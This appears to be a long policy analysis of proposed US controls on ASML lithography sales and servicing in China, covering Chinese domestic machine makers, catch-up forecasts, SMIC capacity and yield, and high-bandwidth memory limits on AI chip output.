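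As a product, an immersion machine is most like EUV photoresist, because very few companies can make either and money alone doesn't buy the knowledge. This comparison counts against Fouquet's warning, since South Korea did not build a photoresist industry to rival Japan's under the threat of a cutoff, at least in the first two years. But Japan's restriction was mild and partly temporary, and Samsung could still buy from a Japanese company's factory in Belgium. The MATCH Act would block that kind of workaround, so Chinese fabs would have a much stronger reason to keep paying for a local machine through years of poor results.

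As a buyer, China today is more like China in 2015. The government was already paying for its own processors before the US blocked sales of Intel's, and it was willing to use the domestic ones despite their faults. It could do the same with lithography machines, although a fab, unlike a supercomputing centre, has to sell its chips.

The satellite case is weaker evidence for Fouquet's argument than it first appears. Alcatel gained customers because the US acted alone, so supporters of the MATCH Act could cite the case as a reason to make allies adopt the same controls. The case is more useful as a warning about controls that rely on American parts. If Washington used Cymer's light sources to control ASML's exports, ASML and its European suppliers would have the same motive as Alcatel to remove American technology from their products. They might find this just as difficult, since Thales Alenia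 Space wrongly believed for about a decade that it had done so.

All three comparisons fail on market size. China was a small customer for foreign satellites, Tianhe-2 was a single computer, and South Korea spent only tens of millions of dollars a year on Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Chinese fabs bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, each costing tens of millions of dollars. A Chinese company that could make a usable immersion machine would start with a home market worth billions of dollars a year, far more than any replacement supplier had in these three cases.

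## How close China is to making its own lithography machines

In July 2026, news outlets reported that China had begun "mass producing" its own immersion machines. The planned output for the year was about five, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. These machines could be a first step toward the strong competitor Fouquet predicts, but that depends on what fabs can do with them.

### From a prototype to competitive chips

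A new lithography machine has to pass several milestones, which news reports often run together:

1. A prototype produces light or prints a test pattern in a laboratory.
2. The maker delivers a first machine to a chipmaker for testing.
3. The chipmaker accepts the machine for a production line, after months of trial wafers.
4. The maker builds machines in volume, and fabs use them to print chips for sale.
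5. Those chips cost about as much as chips printed with ASML's machines.

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

The last milestone depends much more on accuracy than on the price of the machine. An ASML immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If it exposes 250 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year over ten years, each exposure costs about $4.50. A Chinese machine at half the price that exposes only 100 wafers an hour would cost about $5.60 per exposure. If a finished wafer needs 40 exposures, the slower machine adds about $45 to its cost. But if poor overlay spoils 5 percent of the chips on a wafer worth $10,000, the fab loses $500,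 so it can tolerate a slow machine more easily than an inaccurate one.

### SMEE's attempts since 2002

SMEE started in 2002 with a government assignment to build a dry 193 nm machine. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, the effort fell well short, and the government launched another in 2008. In the early 2010s, SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm machine, then discontinued it because few customers were interested. It built a prototype of its 193 nm machine, the SSA600, in 2011, but the AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of it since.

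Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* instead says that the SSA600, meant for 90 nm chips, was in mass production by May 2025. Both accounts could be true if SMEE has been building machines that fabs rarely use. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine".

SMEE has had more success with simple machines for packaging, the stage at which factories enclose and connect finished chips. These machines probably explain why Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese-made share of lithography purchases at 18 percent, while the CSET figures imply less than 1 percent.

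SMEE's planned immersion machine, the SSA800, is meant for 28 nm-generation chips. TechInsights' *SMEE's 193nm Immersion Tool* reported that a post in December 2023 suggested the machine was ready but soon disappeared. The AI Futures Project attributes the post to an SMEE shareholder. Tom's Hardware says no fab has deployed the machine.

On 24 November 2026, 快科技 said that SMEE's 28 nm immersion machine had passed acceptance in 2025 and entered volume production in 2026. 快科技 named no source, customer or quantity. The best public evidence of what SMEE can deliver is a government contract from December 2025, worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million), for a machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. The contract doesn't rule out a better SMEE machine, but 快科技 may have confused SMEE with Shanghai Aishengna, a company that took over some of SMEE's engineers.

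### The immersion machines from Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022 and linked to the toolmaker SiCarrier, seems to have progressed faster than SMEE. The Financial Times reported on 16 September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine (Stratfor's *China* (2025)). The newspaper compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008, and said that SMIC might use it in production from 2027. According to 3DTested's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*, SMIC was more likely to have printed only its first test patterns than to be making real chips.

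The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the July 2026 production start, citing two people familiar with it. The next day, Potkin's Reuters article *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one source. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

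Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were expected to receive the first ones. ASML's shares fell 8 percent on the day of the first report and about 10 percent over two days, which cut its market value by more than €60 billion, according to Sterling.

That was a large reaction to a machine that, according to Potkin's source, still needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's models. Potkin expected deliveries later in the year, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. There was no report that a fab had accepted one for production. JPMorgan's analysts told clients that making a handful of machines was very different from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

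Even 20 machines would be less than a quarter of the 90 that Chinese fabs bought from ASML in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components in Aishengna's machines come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers limited the 2026 output.

The lens may be a more serious limit. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the projection lenses come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for lithography optics. The lenses could come from used ASML machines. If so, Aishengna can build only as many machines as it can find lenses for, and each one may use up an old ASML machine.

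Huawei now coordinates much of this work, according to the same report. It invests in the suppliers, helps them get their machines into fabs, and is testing the immersion machine on its own production lines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, compared Huawei's role to project management and said the work needed "a central orchestrating power". Huawei's role matters because SMEE never had a large customer committed to making its machines work. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

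Chinese companies and institutes often have reason to exaggerate such progress. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that state funding produces many projects that have strong political support but are technically unviable, and that announcements serve as signals to audiences at home and abroad. Aishengna fits this explanation less well than most do, because it has no website and has announced nothing. Its secrecy also makes the story harder to check.

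### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's largest EUV machines are about the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip.

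The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Some recruits work under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together, while a camera films each desk. The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, so it is stronger evidence that China can assemble a machine than that it can make the parts.

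The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Reliable production can come years after a machine prints its first working chips. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, made this distinction in The Star and thought China could manage a one-off demonstration. The article, *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), called mass production before 2030 highly unlikely.

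The most notable EUV announcement since then concerns only one component, the light source. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company says 90 percent of the prototype's components are Chinese and that it needs three to five years to commercialise the technology. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Ahn was unimpressed and told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that the South Korean company Esol, which makes EUV sources for inspection equipment, could describe its own work in equally grand terms.

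The same month, Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relies on DUV machines while domestic teams develop EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei is closely involved in the EUV project and would gain prestige from a breakthrough, so Yu's admission is good evidence that no EUV machine is ready for production.

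| Machine or component | Milestone reached by late 2026 | Claim or plan |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's SSA600, dry DUV | Built, but little evidence of use in fabs | Mass production by May 2025 |
| SMEE's SSA800, immersion | Prototype at most | Volume production in 2026, without a source |
| Aishengna's immersion machine | In or near factory testing | About 20 machines in 2027 |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Laboratory prototype | Working chips by 2028, or more realistically 2030 |
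| Langdao Silex's EUV light source | Prototype of one component | Commercial use in three to five years |

### What makes the machines so hard to build

An EUV light source fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits the light. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A source at the Harbin Institute of Technology delivers around 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. Another Chinese team is led by Lin Nan, who once led light-source technology at ASML. Its source converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. At 3.42 percent, the laser would have to be 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same amount of light.

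Weak light makes the machine slow, because each part of the wafer needs a fixed dose of light. Suppose a machine with a 600-watt light source handles 200 wafers an hour, spending 9 seconds exposing each wafer and 9 seconds on everything else. With a 15-watt source, exposure would take 40 times as long, or 6 minutes, and the machine would handle about 10 wafers an hour.

The Harbin source also uses an electrical discharge to help create the plasma, an approach the industry has mostly abandoned. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* notes that only one EUV machine with a discharge source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. ASML chose a more complex source because it could produce more light. Chinese companies seem closer to a usable light source for immersion machines, which use a well-established type of laser. The Swiss bank UBS sees a surge in Chinese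 patents for light sources and lasers as a sign of progress.

Optics are the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines, according to Reuters' sources. An EUV mirror reflects at best about 70 percent of the light, and the light bounces off many mirrors on its way to the wafer. After ten mirrors, only 2.8 percent remains. If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead, 1.3 percent would remain, and the machine would run at about half the speed. Errors in the shape of the mirrors also blur the pattern, which more light can't fix. Zeiss needs months to make one mirror. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which got the prototype's optical system working, has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

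The lenses in immersion machines are also difficult to make. Aishengna's search for Zeiss lenses suggests that it has no Chinese lens that is as good.

**The wafer stage** moves the wafer under the optics. ASML's fastest immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, or one every 11 seconds. Each wafer needs roughly a hundred exposures, so the machine has about a tenth of a second to make each one and move to the next. The stage has to accelerate hard and then settle to within nanometres of the right position, without trapping bubbles in the water under the lens. ASML saves time by using two stages, so the machine can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Aishengna has not disclosed how many wafers an hour its machine can process.

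Overlay depends on the stage, optics, sensors and software working together. ASML's advanced DUV machines achieve 1.3 nm, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. The older NXT:1950i achieved 2.5 nm. If Aishengna's machine only matches it, the machine would be slightly too inaccurate to need a Dutch licence, since the controls on immersion machines stop at 2.40 nm.

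An overlay error nearly twice as large matters considerably when a fab uses multiple patterning. Tom's Hardware says the Chinese machine can reportedly reach 7 nm chips with this technique. The machine may be able to print such chips, but with overlay like that of the NXT:1950i, many of them would probably not work.

Engineers need **factory data** to control all the other components. When a machine runs day and night in a fab, its engineers can see how parts drift, heat up and wear out, and which faults damage chips. They use the data to correct the machine and design the next one. The AI Futures Project quotes a TSMC manager who described ASML and TSMC as "one team" in developing EUV.

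@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, thinks the real barrier for Chinese toolmakers is the data that ASML's machines generate. He says that ASML uses these data to improve its designs, and that even the fabs running the machines can't see them. By his estimate, China has 350 advanced ASML machines in operation, 70 times as many as Aishengna planned to build in 2026. Chinese engineers can copy a part, but they can gather this kind of data only by running their own machines for years.

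A finished Chinese machine would still need imported materials. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

### Estimates of when China will catch up

Forecasters seem to disagree by a decade or more, but often they are predicting different milestones.

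| Forecast | Immersion machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fouquet, 2024 | No date | China 10 to 15 years behind |
| Reuters' sources, December 2025 | No date | Working chips around 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm chips on a commercial scale, 2032 to 2038 | 5 nm chips on a commercial scale, 2037 to 2044 |
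| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years, so 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely within ten years |

Patel and the AI Futures Project could both be right about EUV. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so a Chinese machine at that stage in 2030 might still be many years from large-scale use.

UBS and the AI Futures Project also disagree less about immersion machines than their dates suggest. If Aishengna were making good machines for 28 nm chips in 2030, UBS's forecast for machine production would be right. But fabs might still need several more years to use them to make 7 nm chips in large numbers, the milestone the AI Futures Project is forecasting.

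The AI Futures Project starts its estimate with how long the same steps took elsewhere. The industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018. If China takes as long, counting from SMEE's founding in 2002, it would reach the same point in 2032. Counting from the first sale of a 248 nm machine gives a later date. ASML made that sale 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips, and SMEE made it in 2011, so China would get there in 2038.

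A second method compares individual machines. The AI Futures Project judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to produce the NXT:1980i, and TSMC's 7 nm chips came three years after that. At the same pace, China would produce a machine like the NXT:1980i in 2033 and make 7 nm chips with its own machines in 2036.

The forecast appeared a month before the news about Aishengna, but that news would move it only a year earlier. ASML began shipping the NXT:1950i in 2009, six years before the NXT:1980i and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. If Aishengna's machine reached the level of the NXT:1950i in 2026, the same intervals would give 2032 or 2035.

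The AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen EUV prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. By this comparison, China was 17 to 19 years behind in 2025, a larger gap than Fouquet estimated in 2024. But China may need less time than that to catch up, because its engineers know which designs worked. For example, they can skip ASML's failed experiments with xenon and go straight to tin.

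All these dates are based on the history of very few companies, and the EUV dates on ASML's alone. China could move faster than ASML did because it has generous state funding, former ASML employees, stolen or second-hand technology, and AI tools that ASML's engineers lacked. It could also be slower, because its suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or the German laser maker Trumpf, and its chipmakers are less capable partners than TSMC. The AI Futures Project considers the mid-2030s a reasonable starting estimate for immersion machines and thinks anyone who predicts the 2020s needs strong evidence.

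The Chinese industry's own goals are close to that forecast. Prominent academics and company executives suggested several goals to reach by 2030, including a stable production line for 14 nm chips and a trial run of an all-Chinese line for 7 nm. If China met those goals, large-scale production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines would follow in the early 2030s.

### Why even Nikon struggles to sell immersion machines

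@lithos_graphein rejects the estimates near 2030 because he thinks a good machine is not enough. He says Nikon already makes immersion machines as good as ASML's but can't get them into advanced fabs. Market shares support at least his point about adoption. According to figures cited by the AI Futures Project, ASML had 98.7 percent of the immersion market in 2024 and Nikon had 1.3 percent.

A fab has good reasons to stay with one supplier. Each machine distorts patterns slightly differently, so layers are harder to align when one is printed on an ASML machine and the next on a Nikon machine. The fab has also tuned its process and trained its staff for the machines it owns. A rival's machines therefore have to be enough better than ASML's to justify switching, and without customers the rival lacks the factory data it needs to improve them.

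@lithos_graphein concludes that selling China some immersion machines will keep Chinese companies out of the market indefinitely. This is a stronger version of Fouquet's case for the generation gap and adds a mechanism. In his view, the US has no reason to hurry, because the chips China can make today will become obsolete.

But Nikon has to win over fabs that are free to buy from ASML. Chinese fabs wouldn't have that choice under the MATCH Act, so Nikon's failure is weak evidence of how Aishengna would do after a ban. Even without a ban, Beijing can press SMIC to use a Chinese machine, while no government has forced TSMC to buy from Nikon. Huawei also has a reason to help Aishengna through years of poor results, because it needs chips that TSMC can't make for it.

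His claim that Nikon's machines are equally good also rests mostly on his own experience. If the machines are less accurate or less productive, Nikon's low market share would mainly show that fabs want the best machine available.

### How the estimates affect Fouquet's warning

If UBS is right about immersion machines, China will soon have an alternative to ASML whether or not Congress passes the bill, and a ban would deprive Chinese fabs of good immersion machines for only a few years. Fouquet would be right that a competitor was coming, but the generation gap would not have prevented it. Aishengna developed its machine while Chinese fabs were still buying many immersion machines from ASML.

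Estimates in the mid-2030s better support the case made by the bill's supporters. They imply that a ban could limit China's production of advanced chips for most of a decade, including the years when supporters expect AI to matter most. Fouquet's own estimate also supports their case, although it was for EUV machines, which China already can't buy.

However, those later dates partly reflect Chinese fabs' reluctance to use inferior machines while they can buy from ASML. The AI Futures Project considers adoption by chipmakers one of the most important signs to watch. A ban would remove that reluctance, so a forecast based on ASML's ordinary commercial history could be too late. But a ban would not give Aishengna better lenses or years of factory data, so the competitor might arrive a few years sooner and still be far off.

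The history of Chinese lithography partly supports Fouquet's warning. SMEE made little progress in the two decades when Chinese fabs could buy most of the machines they wanted. Yuliangsheng dates from 2022, the year of the first broad US controls, and Aishengna from August 2023, a month before the Dutch controls took effect. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that the American controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". The timing fits her explanation, though the state was also spending more on chips in those years and the engineers were building on SMEE's earlier work.

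Aishengna's first customers will be a better test of whether selling older ASML machines keeps a Chinese rival out. It no longer does if a fab that can still get an NXT:1980i accepts the Chinese machine for regular production. If such fabs test the machine but keep buying from ASML, @lithos_graphein's argument will look much stronger, and a ban would remove the main obstacle to Aishengna's sales.

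## What ASML's machines in China do for AI chips, and what a cutoff would change

Until a Chinese company can supply immersion machines that fabs trust, China's AI chips depend on the ones ASML has already delivered. A ban on new sales would leave those machines running, while a ban on servicing would make them less accurate and reliable over time. How much either ban would cut China's output of AI chips depends on what limits that output now, and lithography is only one of the limits.

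### How SMIC makes Huawei's chips without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors with multiple patterning, which prints the finest layers in several passes. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to AEI. About a dozen layers are so fine that an immersion machine needs two to four exposures for each. AEI estimates that SMIC uses 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC, which can print such layers with EUV.

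The chips are also less dense. The research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC is also slower. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

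Yield is a particular problem for AI processors because they are so large. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) of about 665 mm² each. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 percent, which implies 0.26 defects per cm². At that rate, 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 35 percent of 400 mm² dies. Huawei chose two dies of about 400 mm² for its newer Ascend 950, probably for this reason. Real yields can be higher than these estimates because a chipmaker can switch off a damaged part of a processor and sell the rest.

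Some of the Ascend chips Huawei has sold so far use dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. In 2024, Huawei got around US controls by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. AEI says most of the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 used TSMC dies. As that stock runs out, SMIC has to replace it before Huawei's total output can grow.

### Estimates of capacity and yield

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a low estimate of China's capacity for advanced chips from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave an estimate more than twice as high and called it conservative. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives an even higher estimate. Morgan Stanley counted only wafers for AI chips and expected poor yields to hold SMIC back, according to Zafar's *Morgan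 Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, citing Nikkei | Below 20,000 in early 2026, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years | 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips in China |
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7 nm and below |
| 钛媒体 | 70,000 at the end of 2026 (target) | SMIC's main 7 nm-class process |
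| Zafar, citing Morgan Stanley | At most 18,000 by 2027 | AI chips at SMIC |

The Nikkei and SemiAnalysis figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Nikkei's sources may have counted the wafers that fabs finish, while SemiAnalysis may have measured how many the equipment could produce. The 钛媒体 column deserves the least weight, because it gives Huawei 43 percent of the capacity but only 15,000 of the 70,000 wafers, which is 21 percent.

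Yield estimates are just as uncertain. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI processors to be 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to a news report reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* on a defence forum. The 钛媒体 column says SMIC's yield had just passed 50 percent that year.

### How far yield moves the number of chips

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², which would be enough for 106 dies of 665 mm² if the wafer were not round. Allowing for the incomplete dies around the edge, it holds about 80. A chip like the 910C needs two good ones, so

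chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × 80 × yield / 2

The table uses the two yields above. It assumes that every wafer carries AI dies of this size and that no dies are lost in packaging. The figure of 10,000 wafers in the first row is also an assumption, set at half of Nikkei's upper limit.

| Wafers a month | Chips a year at 30% yield | Chips a year at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 million | 2.4 million |
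| 20,000 | 2.9 million | 4.8 million |
| 60,000 | 8.6 million | 14.4 million |

If SMIC processes 10,000 wafers a month, raising the yield from 30 to 50 percent adds nearly a million chips a year. At 30 percent, it would need about 6,700 more wafers a month to make them. So China can increase its output considerably without buying another lithography machine, as long as its engineers keep improving the process. But if the yield fell from 30 to 20 percent, SMIC would make a third fewer chips even with every machine still running.

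The figure in the last row is far above anyone's estimate of what Huawei produces. If SemiAnalysis is right about capacity, either most of those wafers must be going to phone chips and other products, or something other than wafer supply is limiting Huawei's output.

### China's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei was then aiming for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI's higher figure agrees with a later Wall Street Journal report about Huawei's own expectations.

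Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in the same year, each much more powerful than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's chips will therefore provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is at most 6 percent.

Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer that relies on SMIC, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. If it met that target and its chips were as powerful as Huawei's average Ascend, the two companies together would reach about 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

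These figures compare theoretical arithmetic speed. Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Its Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but only about 15 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. But Huawei's software is much less mature, so its customers probably get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

### High-bandwidth memory

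Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor, to supply data fast enough that the processor isn't left idle. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026.

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how little Huawei can rely on Chinese HBM so far:

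| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are rough because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' sales. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

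Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, put more weight on wafers. Both accounts can be true, because the shortage depends on who is buying. Huawei is SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips and can probably get wafers before it can get memory, while a smaller designer may get neither. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company was raising prices. The capacity figure includes all of SMIC's older chips, but it shows that the company has no trouble filling its fabs. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

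If memory limits China's AI chip production, one more immersion machine at SMIC adds few AI chips this year. But the memory makers YMTC and CXMT (China's main hope for HBM) also depend on ASML's DUV machines, according to Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. A ban on immersion machines might affect AI chips through CXMT sooner than through SMIC, because CXMT has further to expand.

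### How many machines ASML has in China

Two very different figures circulate for the number of ASML machines in China. One is about 1,400 and the other about 350.

The larger figure, 1,400, comes from a late 2023 interview with Shen Bo, who ran ASML's Chinese business. He counted both lithography machines and metrology machines, which measure wafers but do not print on them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) presumed that fewer than 600 of the 1,400 were for lithography. The 600 in that headline was a translation error. ASML had been describing how many DUV machines a year it wanted to be able to build for the whole world. Liang and Hsiao, in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, wrote that most of the machines might not be used for advanced chips.

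The smaller figure is for immersion machines in late 2026. @lithos_graphein cites it without naming its source and values the machines at more than $25 billion. AEI's figure is "several hundred".

ASML's sales suggest that 350 machines is about right. China bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. In 2023 it accounted for 45 percent of ASML's immersion sales, which would be 58 machines if ASML shipped the same number that year as in 2024, which Tom's Hardware puts at 129. If China took half of the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, it bought about 250 from 2021 through 2025. The other hundred could easily have been bought before 2021 or this year.

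On these assumptions, China had fewer than 200 immersion machines when Shen gave his interview, or at most one in seven of the 1,400. The rest were dry DUV machines, older lithography machines and measuring equipment. Some of the 350 may be in foreign-owned fabs, which the MATCH Act would exempt.

### If ASML could no longer sell new machines

A sales ban would work slowly, because China already has more immersion machines than its AI chips need. AEI calculates that one machine could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. One machine could still handle 10,000 advanced wafers a year under the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that it makes only half that many passes and that each wafer needs 120, all on immersion machines. At that rate, SMIC would need 72 machines to process 60,000 wafers a month, and China would need 120 to reach its reported goal of 100,000 a month.

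So even meeting the goal would take only about a third of the machines already in the country. The others make memory, car chips, phone components and much else. A sales ban would force Beijing to choose between these uses, and it would probably put AI chips first. Makers of ordinary chips would face much of the resulting shortage, unless they could buy early Chinese-made machines.

The choice is harder than the arithmetic suggests because the machines are not interchangeable. An older machine may not place patterns accurately enough for multiple patterning. A fab that takes a machine from another fab also has to install it, calibrate it and match it to the other machines on its line, work that ASML normally does. A sales ban would therefore restrict China much more if ASML also had to stop servicing machines there.

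Fabs can also get more out of the machines they have. The Financial Times found that Chinese fabs were upgrading wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems with parts from unofficial suppliers and help from independent engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. In December 2024 the US restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multiple patterning. AEI says Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own software.

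### What fails first without servicing

A service ban would start to affect existing production within months. A BusinessLIVE explainer (2024) describes a hypothetical Chinese chipmaker whose $60 million immersion machine loses ASML's support. Paul Triolo, an American expert on China's technology industry, expected a decline over weeks or months rather than a sudden stop.

The machine's accuracy would probably decline first. It constantly corrects itself using measurements and settings that engineers have to check, and its overlay gets worse if nobody recalibrates it properly. Multiple patterning tolerates very little overlay error, so AI chips would be affected before most others, at first through lower yield.

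A shortage of spare parts would be the next problem. ASML keeps parts close to its customers and fills more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours, according to its customer support page. It also has a repair centre in Beijing. Without that supply, a fault that now stops a machine for a day could stop it for weeks. Some parts, such as the discharge chamber in the laser, wear out and need regular replacement. Others, such as lenses and precision stages, may last for many years, but if one fails, the fab has nowhere else to buy a new one.

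Losing software updates would probably matter least at first, since a machine can still print without them. The fab would miss fixes for known faults and improvements in speed and accuracy. It would also lose access to ASML's specialists, who have seen rare faults on hundreds of other machines.

Losses from machine downtime and lower yield multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SMIC's machines are available 60 percent of the time instead of 90, and that its yield falls from 30 to 20 percent. Each change alone would cut its output by a third, and together they would cut it by 56 percent. SMIC could make up for the idle hours by taking machines from less important work, but extra machines would not restore the yield.

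A cutoff would also affect the supply of finished chips only after a delay. With an eight-month production cycle, some of the chips Huawei received six months after a cutoff would come from wafers whose finest layers SMIC had printed beforehand.

### Three forecasts of what would happen next

Supporters of a service ban expect China's machines to deteriorate quickly without ASML's maintenance. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) predicted that China's immersion machines would degrade significantly within a year. It relied on one unnamed expert, who said that ASML has to maintain the machines about every six months. AEI gives the same interval. The dispute is over what happens to a machine that misses a service or gets one from somebody else, and neither source shows this.

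Fouquet expects other technicians to take over if ASML's engineers leave. He told a forum in November, with a senior US State Department official present, that the machines would not stop, according to 快科技. China has the technicians, because much of the work already takes place there. BusinessLIVE noted that Chinese engineers barred from working for ASML could be rehired to maintain the same machines. The unofficial upgrades are also good evidence for his view, since anyone who can replace a wafer stage can presumably handle a lot of routine maintenance. But the engineers doing those upgrades seem to depend on second-hand ASML parts, and ASML can still repair the machines if something goes wrong.

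@lithos_graphein goes further and expects a cutoff to help China build its own machines. He argues that once ASML left, a Chinese toolmaker such as Aishengna could service all of the company's machines in China and take them apart. It could also get the machine data, and he considers the lack of that data the real barrier for Chinese toolmakers. He calls this "an irreversible catastrophe" for Washington.

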